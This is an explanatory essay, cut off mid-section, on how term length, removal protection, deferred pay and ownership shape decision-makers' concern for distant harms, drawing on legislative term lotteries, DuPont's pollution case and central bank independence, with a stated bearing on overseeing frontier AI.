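# How Tenure, Pay and Ownership Shape Concern for Distant Risks, and What This Means for Overseeing Frontier AI

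## How length of service and ownership can affect concern for distant harm

Decisions about dams, waste stores and chemical plants often have their worst consequences long after the people who made them have left. Economists and political scientists treat this as a problem of time horizons, meaning how far into the future a decision-maker gives real weight to consequences. The usual worry is that people look ahead only as far as they expect to keep their post, shares or fund. Institutions have tried to lengthen time horizons with longer terms, protection against dismissal, delayed pay and unusual forms of ownership. The same worry now applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, because directors, investors and regulators may make decisions whose harms appear only after they have moved on.

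Tsunamis in 1896 and 1933 killed 439 people in the Japanese fishing village of Fudai, and its mayor, Kotoku Wamura, later wanted to build a 51-foot-high floodgate across the cove where most villagers lived. The village council balked at the size, landowners resented having to sell, and critics called the project a waste of money that could have gone to something with quicker benefits. Construction lasted from 1972 to 1984. Wamura left office in 1987 and died in 1997. On 11 March 2011, 14 years after his death, waves of up to 66 feet reached Fudai and the village lost no homes, while the 33-foot walls of the nearby town of Taro failed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A visionary mayor saved town in Japan* (2011).

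Few officials can expect voters to thank them for spending on disaster prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election returns. They found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness before one, although they estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the usual reading of that result. In their surveys, large majorities of Americans favour prevention, even if it means higher taxes or less relief, and ballot measures on prevention pass as often as other measures do. They suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention and that officials underestimate support for it. The two findings are compatible, and under either one a mayor deciding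 this year's budget can't expect voters to reward spending on prevention.

Still, Fudai is a favorable example. The prefecture and the central government split the cost of 3.56 billion yen, so the village gave up less than that figure suggests. The story also reached the newspapers because a tsunami came 27 years after the gate was finished. A mayor who built an equally sensible gate on a coast where no tsunami came would have been remembered as foolish.

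### A simple model

Two words that sound alike need separating first. Term length is the period for which someone is formally appointed or elected; tenure is how long the person actually stays, which is often shorter. What matters for the time horizon is the stay that the person expects. A simple formula gives the weight that a decision-maker puts on a consequence t years ahead:

weight = d^t × [S(t) + c × (1 − S(t))]

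Here d is a yearly discount factor, a little below 1, that represents ordinary impatience. S(t) is the probability that the person is still in post after t years. The number c, from 0 to 1, measures how much the person cares about what happens after leaving, whether from conscience, concern for reputation or deferred pay. A person still in post feels the consequence in full, while one who has left feels only the fraction c of it.

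Suppose that the chance of leaving is the same every year. If the average stay is m years, that chance is 1/m, and S(t) = (1 − 1/m)^t. The table uses three values of m. The shortest, 1.75 years, is the 21-month average stay of the heads of the American nuclear cleanup programme. Seven years is close to the average for chief executives of large listed companies who left in 2025, which was 7.1 years according to the *Global CEO Turnover Index* of the executive-search firm Russell Reynolds Associates. That average varies, and O'Kelley and Combe of the same firm give 9.0 years for departures in the first half of 2026. Fourteen years is double seven. The weights assume d = 0.97.

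| Average stay (m) | S(5) | S(30) | Weight at 5 years, c = 0.2 | Weight at 30 years, c = 0.2 | Weight at 30 years, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 years | 1% | 0% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 7 years | 46% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 14 years | 69% | 11% | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Lengthening service from 1.75 years to seven nearly triples the weight given to a harm five years off. For a harm thirty years off, the same change does almost nothing, because hardly anyone in either group will still be there. Once S(t) is close to zero, the bracket is roughly c, so the only way to raise the weight is to make people care more about what follows their departure. Tripling c then triples the weight, and someone with c = 1 would give the distant harm the same weight after one year in office or forty. Wamura's floodgate fits this pattern. Four decades as mayor gave Wamura, who had seen the bodies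 dug out in 1933, time to finish a twelve-year building project, but he would have been over 100 when the wave came, so his motive must have lain mostly in c.

The formula leaves out how much a leader's current results affect the chance of staying in office. Suppose two mayors each have a 70% chance of re-election, but one governs a region where opinion hardly moves, while the other's chances depend closely on this year's growth and services. S(t) is the same for both, but only the second has a reason to make this year look good at the expense of later ones. *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia* (Bonfiglioli and Gancia, 2013) presents a formal model of this incentive. Voters in the model cannot see how able a politician is or how much he or she invests in the future, so they judge by current results, and incumbents underinvest to improve those results. Voters expect this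 and allow for it, but incumbents still underinvest because one who invested properly would look less able than the rest. In this model, underinvestment comes more from the incentive to influence re-election than from the chance of losing.

When results are a noisy guide to a politician's ability, the politician gains less by manipulating them, so uncertainty should make governments more far-sighted. Bonfiglioli and Gancia found that economic volatility was associated with more deficit-cutting in 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000. This is a correlation, and volatility may force governments to cut deficits for other reasons.

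### Four levers

Lawmakers can most directly change how much weight officials give to distant harm by changing how long they serve, either through longer terms or by allowing or forbidding reappointment. The effect depends on the time remaining, which is the same in the last year of a fourteen-year term as in the last year of a two-year term. Many boards and commissions therefore stagger their members' terms to end in different years, so that some members always have many years left to serve.

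A ten-year term offers little security if a minister can end it at any time. Removal protection, a legal rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes, brings actual tenure closer to the formal term. It also weakens the motive that Bonfiglioli and Gancia describe, because the office-holder has less to gain from pleasing whoever could otherwise dismiss them. A single non-renewable term has a similar effect.

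The timing of pay mainly affects c. Shares or options granted earlier vest when they become the holder's own, usually to sell. An executive whose shares vest next spring has a strong interest in next spring's share price. If the company instead requires executives to hold shares for years after they leave, they keep a stake in what happens to it. But that stake gives them no financial reason to care about harms that never affect the share price.

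A company's form of ownership determines who appoints, pays and dismisses its managers, and how long its owners plan to stay. A family that hopes to pass on its company has more reason than a fund with a closing date to care how the company will be doing in thirty years. The form of ownership also affects how much risk owners will accept, since investors can lose no more than they put in, however much damage the company does.

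### Patience and harm to outsiders

All four levers can lengthen a time horizon without increasing concern about external harm, which is harm to people outside the organisation that causes it. A patient owner may still be willing to cause such harm. For example, the American chemical company DuPont was more than 180 years old and known for long-term thinking when, in 1984, it found PFOA in the tap water around its West Virginia plant. It had used PFOA, a toxic chemical that persists in human blood, to make Teflon since 1951. Executives considered stopping, continuing with an incinerator to cut emissions, or continuing without one. They chose to continue without an incinerator, and the company more than doubled production.

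*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs DuPont's choice from internal documents disclosed in litigation. The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. The harm came to at least $369 million, counting only six diseases among 70,000 nearby residents. DuPont eventually paid a little over $1.1 billion in settlements and related costs, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017, but those payments were worth only about $100 million when discounted to 1984. A manager who cared solely about long-run shareholder value would therefore have bought the incinerator only if the chance of being caught seemed higher than 19%. Shapira and Zingales think it seemed lower, given how many unlikely events it took to expose the company.

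Delay partly explains the decision to pollute. If the company had discounted only for the 4.2% inflation that Shapira and Zingales assume, thirty years of incineration would have cost about $31 million, against payments worth roughly $370 million. The break-even chance of being caught would have fallen from 19% to about 8%. Patience would have helped the neighbours, but a patient company that put its chance of being caught at 5% would still have polluted. The company weighed the expected penalty, which also depends on the chance of being caught, and the formula above measures only how much a distant penalty counts.

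DuPont's treatment of its own staff supports the same point, since the same managers, with the same horizon, were careful about insiders but passive about outsiders. After a 1981 study linked PFOA to birth defects in rats, the company moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit but told neither the authorities nor the people living nearby. The memo of a 1984 executive meeting records assurances about workers' exposure but none about the community's.

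Fear for their own reputations did not restrain the executives either. When serious press coverage began in 2003, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired, and journalists did not name the business executives who had made the decision. The reputational part of c in the formula was therefore close to zero. Shapira and Zingales cannot know what odds the executives had in mind, and the documents show real uncertainty about how harmful low doses were. We also cannot tell from a single company how common such choices are. Shapira and Zingales picked DuPont because standard theory would have made it an unlikely offender.

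### What long service costs

Longer service has drawbacks that count against appointing people for life, and the first is weaker accountability. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, a one-term limit frees politicians to invest for the future because they have no re-election to win, but they also work less hard, and voters can no longer vote out incompetent ones. The limit leaves society better off only when the rewards of office are large and long-term policy matters more than getting politicians to work hard and selecting competent ones.

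An executive's knowledge also becomes outdated. In *All good things come to an end*, Limbach, Schmid and Scholz (2015) followed 1,782 large American companies from 1998 to 2011 and found that a company's market value relative to its assets rises for about the first decade of a chief executive's tenure and then declines. This ratio rose by about 4.8% before the peak and fell by 5.2% over the same number of years afterwards. They attribute the decline to executives who no longer suit the changed business and become reluctant to adapt. The peak came sooner in fast-moving industries, and its timing shifted by three to six years depending on how quickly conditions changed. A term that suits a slow-moving field may therefore be too long for a fast-moving one.

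Entrenchment, the ability of long-serving leaders to make themselves hard to remove, is more contested. Limbach and colleagues find that chief executives gain power over their boards with time and are forced out less often. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, think much of this comes from how researchers classify departures, because the standard method counts nearly everyone who leaves at 60 or older as leaving voluntarily. They instead count the departures that would not have happened if performance had been good. By that measure, boards keep replacing weak chief executives, including founders, through most of their tenure. By contrast, *Tenure in office and public procurement*, a study of Italian mayors, reports that longer tenure brought fewer bidders for public works, higher costs and more contracts for local firms.

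### Why comparing long and short tenures misleads

Comparing long-serving leaders with those who left early is a poor way to test these effects, because success itself keeps people in post. Suppose 200 chief executives have identical ability and foresight, and luck gives 100 of them a good first year and 100 a bad one. If boards dismiss half of the unlucky ones, everyone who left early has a bad record and two-thirds of those who stayed have a good one. Someone reading the figures could conclude that long service improves performance, though it had no effect.

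Performance has a large effect on how long leaders stay. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that between 38% and 55% of chief executive departures happen because of performance. In government, Jones (2008), in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, points to evidence that coups are rarer when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. Patient people may also seek out long appointments, and companies that already plan far ahead may be the ones that choose slow vesting.

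The bias could run in either direction for precautions against distant harm. Boards and voters judge leaders by results they can see, and a leader who cuts maintenance or safety research shows better results for a while. Some long-serving leaders may therefore have lasted because they neglected the future.

Researchers get round this by looking for natural experiments, in which chance or an outside rule decides who is treated how. Deaths in office are one source. Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, so the timing had nothing to do with the economy. Growth changed by more than chance would explain after deaths in autocracies, but they detected no effect in democracies. This suggests caution when designing an oversight body, because one person's horizon probably matters less where colleagues, courts or a legislature can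 overrule that person. Limbach and colleagues found that when a chief executive died suddenly, the share price tended to fall if the executive had served less than about 12 years and to rise if he or she had served longer, which supports their account of declining value.

The study of Italian mayors compares towns where the incumbent barely won another term with towns where the incumbent barely lost, assuming the towns are otherwise alike. It checks the result against a March 1993 reform that limited mayors to two terms but left those already in office with one potential extra term.

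Even a well-designed study must measure the right outcome. Growth, share prices and procurement costs are easy to measure, but they don't show whether anyone took precautions for people thirty years in the future. A rising share price may even be misleading, since by Shapira and Zingales's figures, DuPont's shareholders may well have gained from the pollution. Because the harm usually occurs after a study ends, the most informative evidence is about decisions made at the time, including what someone spent on upkeep or research, what they disclosed and what they postponed.

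## Legislators and governors whose term length changed

In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, elections can lead politicians to neglect the future even when voters expect it. Suppose, for example, that a governor of average ability can deliver services worth 100 in a year, and that postponing road maintenance frees money for another 10. Voters can't see the maintenance budget, but they know governors are tempted to cut it, so they expect 110 from an average governor. An average governor who maintains the roads delivers 100 and looks less able than average, while one who postpones the work delivers 110 and only looks average. All governors therefore postpone the work, and the roads decay even though voters aren't deceived.

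The same trap would explain why governments run up debt even though doing so rarely wins votes. Bonfiglioli and Gancia review a study of 74 countries between 1960 and 2003, which found that loose budgets lowered a government's chance of re-election. The distortion depends on delay. When Bonfiglioli and Gancia add to their model a policy whose costs and benefits arrive together, elections can lead politicians to choose the right amount of it. The distortion also depends on concealment, which is easiest with measures such as loan guarantees and off-budget spending. Voters who already expect underinvestment have little reason to pay for closer monitoring.

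Term length matters because it determines how much of an investment's return voters can see before they vote. Neglected roads may look fine after two years and terrible after four. A four-year term should therefore make it politically safer to maintain them, but it doesn't help with a project whose benefits take thirty years to appear. By contrast, in older models going back to Robert Barro in 1973 and John Ferejohn in 1986, frequent elections make politicians work harder because voters can punish them sooner.

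Comparing countries cannot settle the question, because countries choose their term lengths for their own reasons. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, find that each extra year in a head of government's term is associated with government spending that is lower by almost 7% of GDP. That difference is too large to attribute to term length alone. Better evidence comes from a few legislatures that assigned term lengths by lottery.

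### The Argentine lotteries

When Argentina returned to democracy in December 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. The constitution requires half the house to face election every two years, so half of the new members got two-year terms instead of four-year terms. Party delegations split their members into two groups, balanced as far as possible by province. On 20 January 1984, in a public session, an official drew one of two balls from a drum to decide which group would get the longer term. In December 2001, a similar lottery gave senators terms of two, four or six years.

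Dal Bó and Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, compared the groups over the first two years, when both were serving. For the lower house, they counted attendance on the floor and in committee, speeches, committee bills, bills introduced and bills passed. Members with four-year terms attended 57% of committee meetings, against 51% for those with two-year terms, and 82% of floor sessions, against 80%, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Members with four-year terms also got 95% more bills passed. On a combined index, the longer term raised effort by 0.21 standard deviations in the house and 0.46 in the Senate. If effort follows a bell curve, the house figure would lift an average member above roughly 58% of the short-term group. The two house groups had behaved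 alike in the weeks between taking office and the lottery, so they probably did not differ from the start.

Legislators with longer terms worked harder, but *Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008), an early version of the study, shows that a simple model predicts the opposite. Members with four years can spread their work out, and the election that rewards it is further away. The prediction changes if legislators learn by doing. Suppose that mastering tax law takes a member 10 units of effort this year and saves 4 units in every later year in the house. A member with a four-year term is sure of saving 12 units. A member with a two-year term is sure of saving 4, and saves another 8 only if re-elected. With a 50% chance of re-election, the expected saving is 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, which is less than the effort of learning. With a 90% chance it is 11.2, so learning is worthwhile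 and the shorter term matters little. The data fit this pattern, since members in competitive seats responded more to a longer term than members in safe ones.

Campaigning does not seem to explain why members with short terms did less work. If it did, the gap between the two groups should have widened in the second year, as the election approached, but it did not. Six-year senators also outworked four-year senators during the first two years, when neither group had a campaign to run. In the house, distance from Buenos Aires made no difference either, although campaigning should take members from remote provinces away from the capital for longer. Legislators whom Dal Bó and Rossi interviewed suggested that campaigning affected both groups because Argentine parties campaign as teams, and members who are not up for election join in.

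Campaigns work differently in the United States, where candidates raise their own money. After states redraw their district boundaries, the senates of Arkansas, Illinois and Texas draw lots for terms of two or four years. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, found that senators with two-year terms abstained more often, introduced fewer bills and raised and spent more money. They did not seem more responsive to their constituents. The results varied by state, with short-term senators abstaining more in Texas and sponsoring fewer bills in Arkansas, according to the reference site Texapedia. Titiunik attributes the pattern partly to campaigning and partly to a wish to avoid votes that might hurt them. In both sets of lotteries, longer terms raised legislative effort, but the explanations differ.

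Effort is not the same as foresight, however. Dal Bó and Rossi have in mind legislators who invest in their own skills and benefit within a few years. A diligent member can use those skills to pass laws that do great harm in the long run, and this would count as good performance if measured by the number of bills.

### What Indian members talked about

A lottery in India bears more directly on time horizons. The first 216 members of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, took their seats in 1952 expecting to serve six years. On 29 November 1952 the Election Commission drew lots to assign them terms of two, four or six years. *How Political Term Length Shapes Time Horizon in State Building* (Goto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 564,389 sentences that members spoke between the lottery and May 1953.

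Politicians rarely state how far ahead they are thinking, so the researchers used text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers chose seven words that clearly refer to the future, such as "tomorrow" and "upcoming", and seven that refer to the past, such as "yesterday" and "previous". They averaged the embeddings within each set, giving F and P, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction that points from past to future:

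u = (F − P) / |F − P|

A sentence's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and u. Future-oriented sentences score high even if they contain no words about time, as in a sentence about setting up institutions to protect property rights. A second direction runs from words like "emergency" and "urgent" to words like "gradual", "permanent" and "foundational".

Each extra year of term raised the future score by 0.12 and the long-term score by 0.16. The same members' speeches showed no such differences before the lottery. The size of these effects is hard to judge because Goto and colleagues define the scores as running from −1 to 1 but report a standard deviation close to 1 for a random sample of words, which is barely possible on that scale. One of their checks is also puzzling. It gives every member a separate baseline, which should absorb the whole effect because nobody's term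 changed after the lottery. A measure based on grammar is easier to interpret. Each extra year made the main verb of a sentence 1.2 percentage points more likely to be in the future tense, a difference of about 5 points between members with two-year and six-year terms.

Term length in this chamber also affected what members spoke about. With each extra year, members devoted about one percentage point more of their speech to infrastructure and 0.9 points more to land reform. Members with two-year terms devoted about half a point more to defence and half a point more to border disputes than members with six-year terms. Members in all three groups spoke equally often.

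Legislators can talk about the future without providing for it, and a new state with contested borders had good reason to discuss those borders. Some of the words that define the long-term direction, such as "systematic" and "comprehensive", describe a planner's manner as much as a time horizon. Goto and colleagues do find that laws linked to six-year members, such as the Companies Act of 1956, left more traces in legislation from the 1980s onwards than laws linked to two-year members. They treat this as suggestive, because members were not assigned to laws by lottery.

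The president had nominated 12 of the chamber's members, and they did not face election. They drew lots like everyone else, but their speeches did not vary with the length of their terms. If that holds more generally, longer terms change people's outlook mainly by postponing an election, and may have little effect on officials who face none. Goto and colleagues acknowledge that 12 people are too few to establish this.

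### Governors

Lotteries show how individual legislators behave when their terms differ from their colleagues', and Titiunik warns against assuming that a whole legislature would behave the same way if everyone's term changed. American states offer evidence on reforms that apply to every holder of an office, because 21 of them extended their governors' terms from two years to four between 1941 and 1992. Cipullo and colleagues collected state budgets from 1937 to 2008 and compared each of these states, for ten years before and after its reform, with states that still had two-year terms. Rhode Island, the last to change, could be compared only with New Hampshire and Vermont.

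This is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, because states chose to reform. But each reform needed a state constitutional amendment and voter approval, and voters had already rejected the idea at least once in half of the states that eventually adopted it, so the timing was partly luck. Before the reforms, budgets in these states had also moved in parallel with those in other states.

After the reforms, spending and revenue fell by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP. Since state spending had averaged 7.4% of GDP, governors with four-year terms spent roughly 5% to 7% less. Deficits hardly changed, because spending and revenue fell by similar amounts.

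Cipullo and colleagues read this as a sign of foresight and conclude that longer terms lead governors to favour investment. Current spending, which covers day-to-day services, fell by a statistically clear 0.3 points, while capital spending, on things like roads and buildings, fell by 0.1 points, which could have been chance. But capital spending was much smaller to begin with, at 1.6% of GDP against 5.7%, so by these estimates it fell by about 6% and current spending by about 5%. The figures are rounded and the capital estimate is imprecise, but they are not evidence that governors protected long-lived projects.

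Tax revenue did not fall, but federal grants dropped by about 10%, and the budget cuts were concentrated in states that the president had won or lost by a wide margin. Some of the change may therefore reflect presidents' choices about where to send money. Longer terms also attracted candidates with more education and more experience in state government, so the estimates combine the effects of new incentives and different people.

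Electoral pressure seems to play a part. The cuts were larger where recent races for governor had been close, and where more families had owned a radio in 1930 and so could follow the governor's actions. They came almost entirely in years without an election. In election years, governors with four-year terms spent as much as those with two-year terms. A longer term gave governors some years in which they could spend less, but an approaching election affected them as much as before.

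Changes of this size could do little to increase officials' concern for distant harms in any case. In the simple model of time horizons, lengthening an official's expected stay from two years to six raises the weight on a harm five years away but barely changes the weight on one thirty years away.

### What politicians believe about voters

Politicians sometimes choose projects that will outlast them by decades, and a survey of Canadian local politicians suggests that the date of the next election has little to do with that choice. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) gave more than 1,500 elected municipal politicians the same dilemma between 2020 and 2022, about a busy bridge in very poor repair. The council can patch the bridge within months, which will keep it going for ten years, or spend five years building a new one that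 will last at least sixty, with heavy traffic disruption in the meantime.

In every year of the survey, most respondents chose the new bridge. When the researchers described the disruption more vividly, support for the bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. Politicians who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the bridge than those who thought voters look further ahead. Overall, 48% leaned towards thinking that voters focus on the short term, and 35% towards the long term. How close the respondent was to an election made no detectable difference to their choice.

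This seems to contradict the lotteries, but Sheffer and colleagues point out that Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, and in Argentina members in competitive seats responded most to term length. The design of the question may also explain part of the result. The new bridge takes five years, so it opens after the next election whether that election is one year away or three. All respondents would therefore face voters who had sat in the traffic but did not yet have the bridge.

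The link with beliefs is only a correlation. Politicians who like big projects may persuade themselves that voters do too, and a politician gives up nothing by choosing a bridge in a survey. Still, it suggests that telling officials what voters think could help, particularly if officials underestimate public support for prevention, as surveys of Americans on disaster spending indicate. The bridge is also a favourable case, because the people who put up with the disruption, or their children, will drive over it. The survey did not ask about a hazard that would fall on another town.

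### Term limits and last terms

Research on "lame ducks", office-holders serving a final term, mostly finds that they perform worse, even though they should be free of any short-sightedness that the next election causes. Cipullo and colleagues summarise studies in which the lack of re-election incentives increased corruption, lowered legislators' productivity and changed fiscal policy. Incentives explained much more of the effect of term limits than differences in who held office. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior* (2021) discusses work by Olson and Rogowski, who found that term limits also made American state legislatures more polarised.

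Arkansas again provides a cleaner test. The lottery that sets the length of a senator's first term also affects how many terms the senator may serve, so chance leaves some senators unable to run again while others still can. Titiunik and Feher (2018), in *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, compared the two groups on bills introduced, passed and co-sponsored, on resolutions and on abstentions. They could not detect an effect on any of the five measures, but the sample was small, so the result is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction.

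Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model predicts that politicians in their last term invest more in the distant future. The lame-duck studies and the Arkansas lottery don't test this, because they measure how much work gets done, how honest it is and what it costs. The governors study doesn't test it either. Cipullo and colleagues find that longer terms reduced spending among governors who could stand again, but they could not estimate the effect among term-limited governors, so the two groups can't be compared.

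### How long a term should be

Evidence that four-year terms work better than two-year terms on some measures does not imply that ten-year terms would work better than four-year ones. In *The Optimal Length of Political Terms* (Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada, 2020), the best length depends on two factors. The first is the cost of changing policy, which everyone bears when a new party takes office and undoes what the last one did. The paper's examples include Brexit and Obamacare. The second is that an incumbent may at any time suffer a lasting loss of competence or public standing, and a long term makes voters wait longer to replace them.

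In the model, terms should be as short as possible if changing policy does no harm, because voters could then replace a worn-out incumbent at once. Terms should last forever if incumbents never wear out and public opinion never moves, because every change of party would then be a pure loss. Between these extremes, longer terms are better when the parties are far apart and when public opinion swings a lot, since both make policy reversals more frequent or more harmful. Shorter terms are better when incumbents wear out quickly or badly. Gersbach and colleagues therefore think that long terms suit posts whose candidates are thoroughly vetted beforehand, such as seats on the US Supreme Court, while outsiders with no record should get short ones.

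Long terms serve a different purpose in this model than in the lotteries. They protect policy from costly reversals but do not make anyone more patient. The best term gets shorter as parties care more about the future. The model also can't be used to set terms for officials who guard against remote dangers, because its politicians and voters look only one period ahead.

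## Central banks

Central banks set short-term interest rates, which influence how fast prices rise. Since the late 1980s, governments have passed hundreds of laws that give those decisions to appointed officials whom politicians cannot easily dismiss. Central bank governors never face voters, unlike members of Argentina's lower house, who eventually had to, whichever term the lottery gave them. Governments chose this arrangement because they expected elections to worsen their own decisions about money.

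### The temptation of surprise inflation

When interest rates fall, people borrow and spend more. Wages and prices take time to adjust, so firms produce more for a while. A government with an election coming therefore gains if inflation is higher than people expected. But workers and firms see this temptation and ask for higher wages and prices in advance. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon built the standard model of it in 1983.

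A small version shows how it works. Suppose output rises 1% above its normal level for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and the government would like output to be 4% above normal. It dislikes both inflation and falling short of that goal, so it tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

loss = inflation² + λ × (4 − output above normal)²

The number λ measures how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. The table takes λ = 1.

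| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0%, as it promised | 0% | 16 |
| 0% | 2% | 2% | 8 |
| 2% | 3% | 1% | 18 |
| 4% | 4% | 0% | 32 |

If people expect no inflation, the government does best by creating 2%, which halves its loss. People who foresee this expect 2%, and the government then prefers 3%. This continues until inflation reaches 4%, where a further surprise would do more harm than good. Output is then back at its normal level, and the loss is twice what it would have been if the government had been able to commit to zero inflation.

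Even a patient government falls into this trap if nobody remembers broken promises. If people do remember, a long time horizon helps the government keep its word. Suppose that after one broken promise people expect 4% inflation for a year before they trust the government again. Breaking the promise leaves the government better off by 8 this year and worse off by 16 next year, so it keeps its word if it gives next year at least half the weight of this year. In the simple model of time horizons, with d = 0.97, a government certain of staying in office gives next year a weight of 0.97. A government that has an even chance of losing power, and does not care what its successor inherits, gives next year a weight of only 0.485, so it breaks the promise.

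### A stricter governor and a longer term

Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was for the government to hand monetary policy to a governor who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, inflation settles at 4 × λ, so a governor with λ = 0.25 lowers it from 4% to 1% without reducing average output. This leaves everyone better off than they would be under a governor who shared the public's preferences.

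A strict governor lets output fall further after a shock. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 2% if the bank did nothing. A governor with λ = 1 lets inflation rise by an extra point, and output falls by only 1%. The strict governor allows just 0.4 points of extra inflation, and output falls by 1.6%. Rogoff therefore recommended a governor stricter than the public, but not one who cares about inflation alone. The remedy also fails if the government can dismiss the governor as soon as strictness hurts, so the governor needs a long term and protection from removal.

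*Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths* (Waller and Walsh, 1996) examines how long a central bank governor's term should be. Long terms reduce the disturbance that elections cause. If one party would appoint a governor who runs 6% inflation and the other a governor who runs 2%, and the polls are even, firms and unions will sign contracts that assume 4%. Whichever party wins, inflation then differs from expectations by two points, and the economy expands or contracts. A governor whose term runs past the election prevents this surprise. But the public's tolerance for inflation may change permanently, and a very long term then keeps in place a governor who suits the old preference. Gersbach and colleagues found a similar trade-off for politicians, between the harm from policy reversals and the decline in incumbents' performance over time.

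Waller and Walsh also find that the best term is longer when the governor is stricter about inflation. A reply, *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths: Comment*, objects that a government chooses both the governor's strictness and the term, so a theory has to work them out together. It adds that if the government gives the governor an inflation target, or a contract that penalises inflation, the right degree of strictness no longer depends on term length.

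### Terms on paper and time in the post

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has a board of seven governors. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for fourteen-year terms. The terms are staggered so that one ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. According to the Federal Reserve, a governor who has served a full term can't serve another, but one who finished someone else's term can then serve a full one.

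If every governor served a full term, a president would fill two of the seven seats in a four-year presidency. Few governors stay that long, and the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives several reasons. Terms run on a fixed calendar, so most new governors take over a partly finished one. Many governors are professors who lose their university posts if they stay away more than two or three years. Frederic Mishkin and Jeremy Stein, both academics, each left after about two years. Ben Bernanke, now a trustee of the AI company Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, began a full fourteen-year term in 2006 and left after eight years, when his time as chair ended.

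Early departures weaken the staggering of governors' terms. Three terms have reached their scheduled end during Donald Trump's two presidencies, but he has appointed five new governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board*. That count excludes Kevin Warsh, who had sat on the board before. Some of the extra seats were vacancies that earlier presidents had left unfilled.

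The chair, who has the most influence on the board, serves four-year terms and depends on the president for reappointment. This gives the chair a motive to please the president that a fourteen-year board seat otherwise removes. Warsh became chair on 22 May 2026. His predecessor, Jerome Powell, has said he will stay on as a governor, and his seat runs until January 2028, according to Brookings. While he stays, the president has one fewer seat to fill.

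The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, avoids that conflict. The six members of its executive board, including the president, serve eight years and cannot serve again. The first members, appointed in 1998, received terms of four to eight years so that later terms would end at different times. But France wanted a French president, and the first president, Wim Duisenberg of the Netherlands, left after little more than five years of his eight-year term. The next two presidents served full terms.

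European law also protects the governors of the national central banks, who sit on the ECB's council. They have terms of at least five years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency barred the governor of its central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office over an alleged bribe. The European Court of Justice annulled the ban the next year because Latvia had not produced enough evidence, and he went back to work. A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023. Rules that stop governments from removing governors on invented charges will sometimes also protect a guilty governor for a while.

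### Independence, turnover and inflation

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti published the first large test in 1992, in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They scored the laws of 72 countries over four decades on provisions such as the governor's term, who can dismiss the governor and how much the bank may lend to the government. They also counted how often governors changed and surveyed specialists in 23 countries. In industrial countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear link to inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed often.

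That contrast makes sense if laws in some countries set terms that no governor completes. Turnover measures tenure directly. *Monetary Policy Shifts and Central Bank Independence* (Qureshi, 2017) covers 42 countries between 1972 and 2006. No rich country in the sample changed its governor more often than about once every three years on average, while Chile did so roughly every year and a half.

But inflation can also shorten a governor's tenure, just as poor results can shorten a chief executive's. If oil prices jump and inflation follows, the finance minister may sack the governor to assign blame. High turnover and high inflation will then appear together, although the turnover did not cause the inflation. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (*Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, 2007) used records from 137 countries between 1970 and 2004 and found that a governor was more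 likely to lose the post in a year of high inflation. Elections and political instability also raised the chance. Once they allowed for inflation's effect on turnover, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries.

Later researchers responded by asking why each governor left. Guillermo Vuletin and Susan Zhu found that removing a governor early or appointing a government ally as the replacement raised inflation, while ordinary changes at the end of a term did not. Qureshi used their records to estimate how far each new governor changed the bank's response to inflation. Early removals and the appointment of allies account for about 25% of the fluctuations in inflation in developing countries and 15% in advanced ones. He found no such effect in the United States or the United Kingdom, although policy did differ from one chair to the next.

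### When governments replace the governor

The most detailed evidence on political replacements comes from Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They collected all 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They counted a change as political if the government pushed out the old governor or chose the new one for political reasons, so a change could be political even if the old governor left on schedule. They set aside changes that followed the normal rules and brought no press reports of a quarrel or political favour, and all three read the news about each remaining case. They did not count resignations over personal scandals as political.

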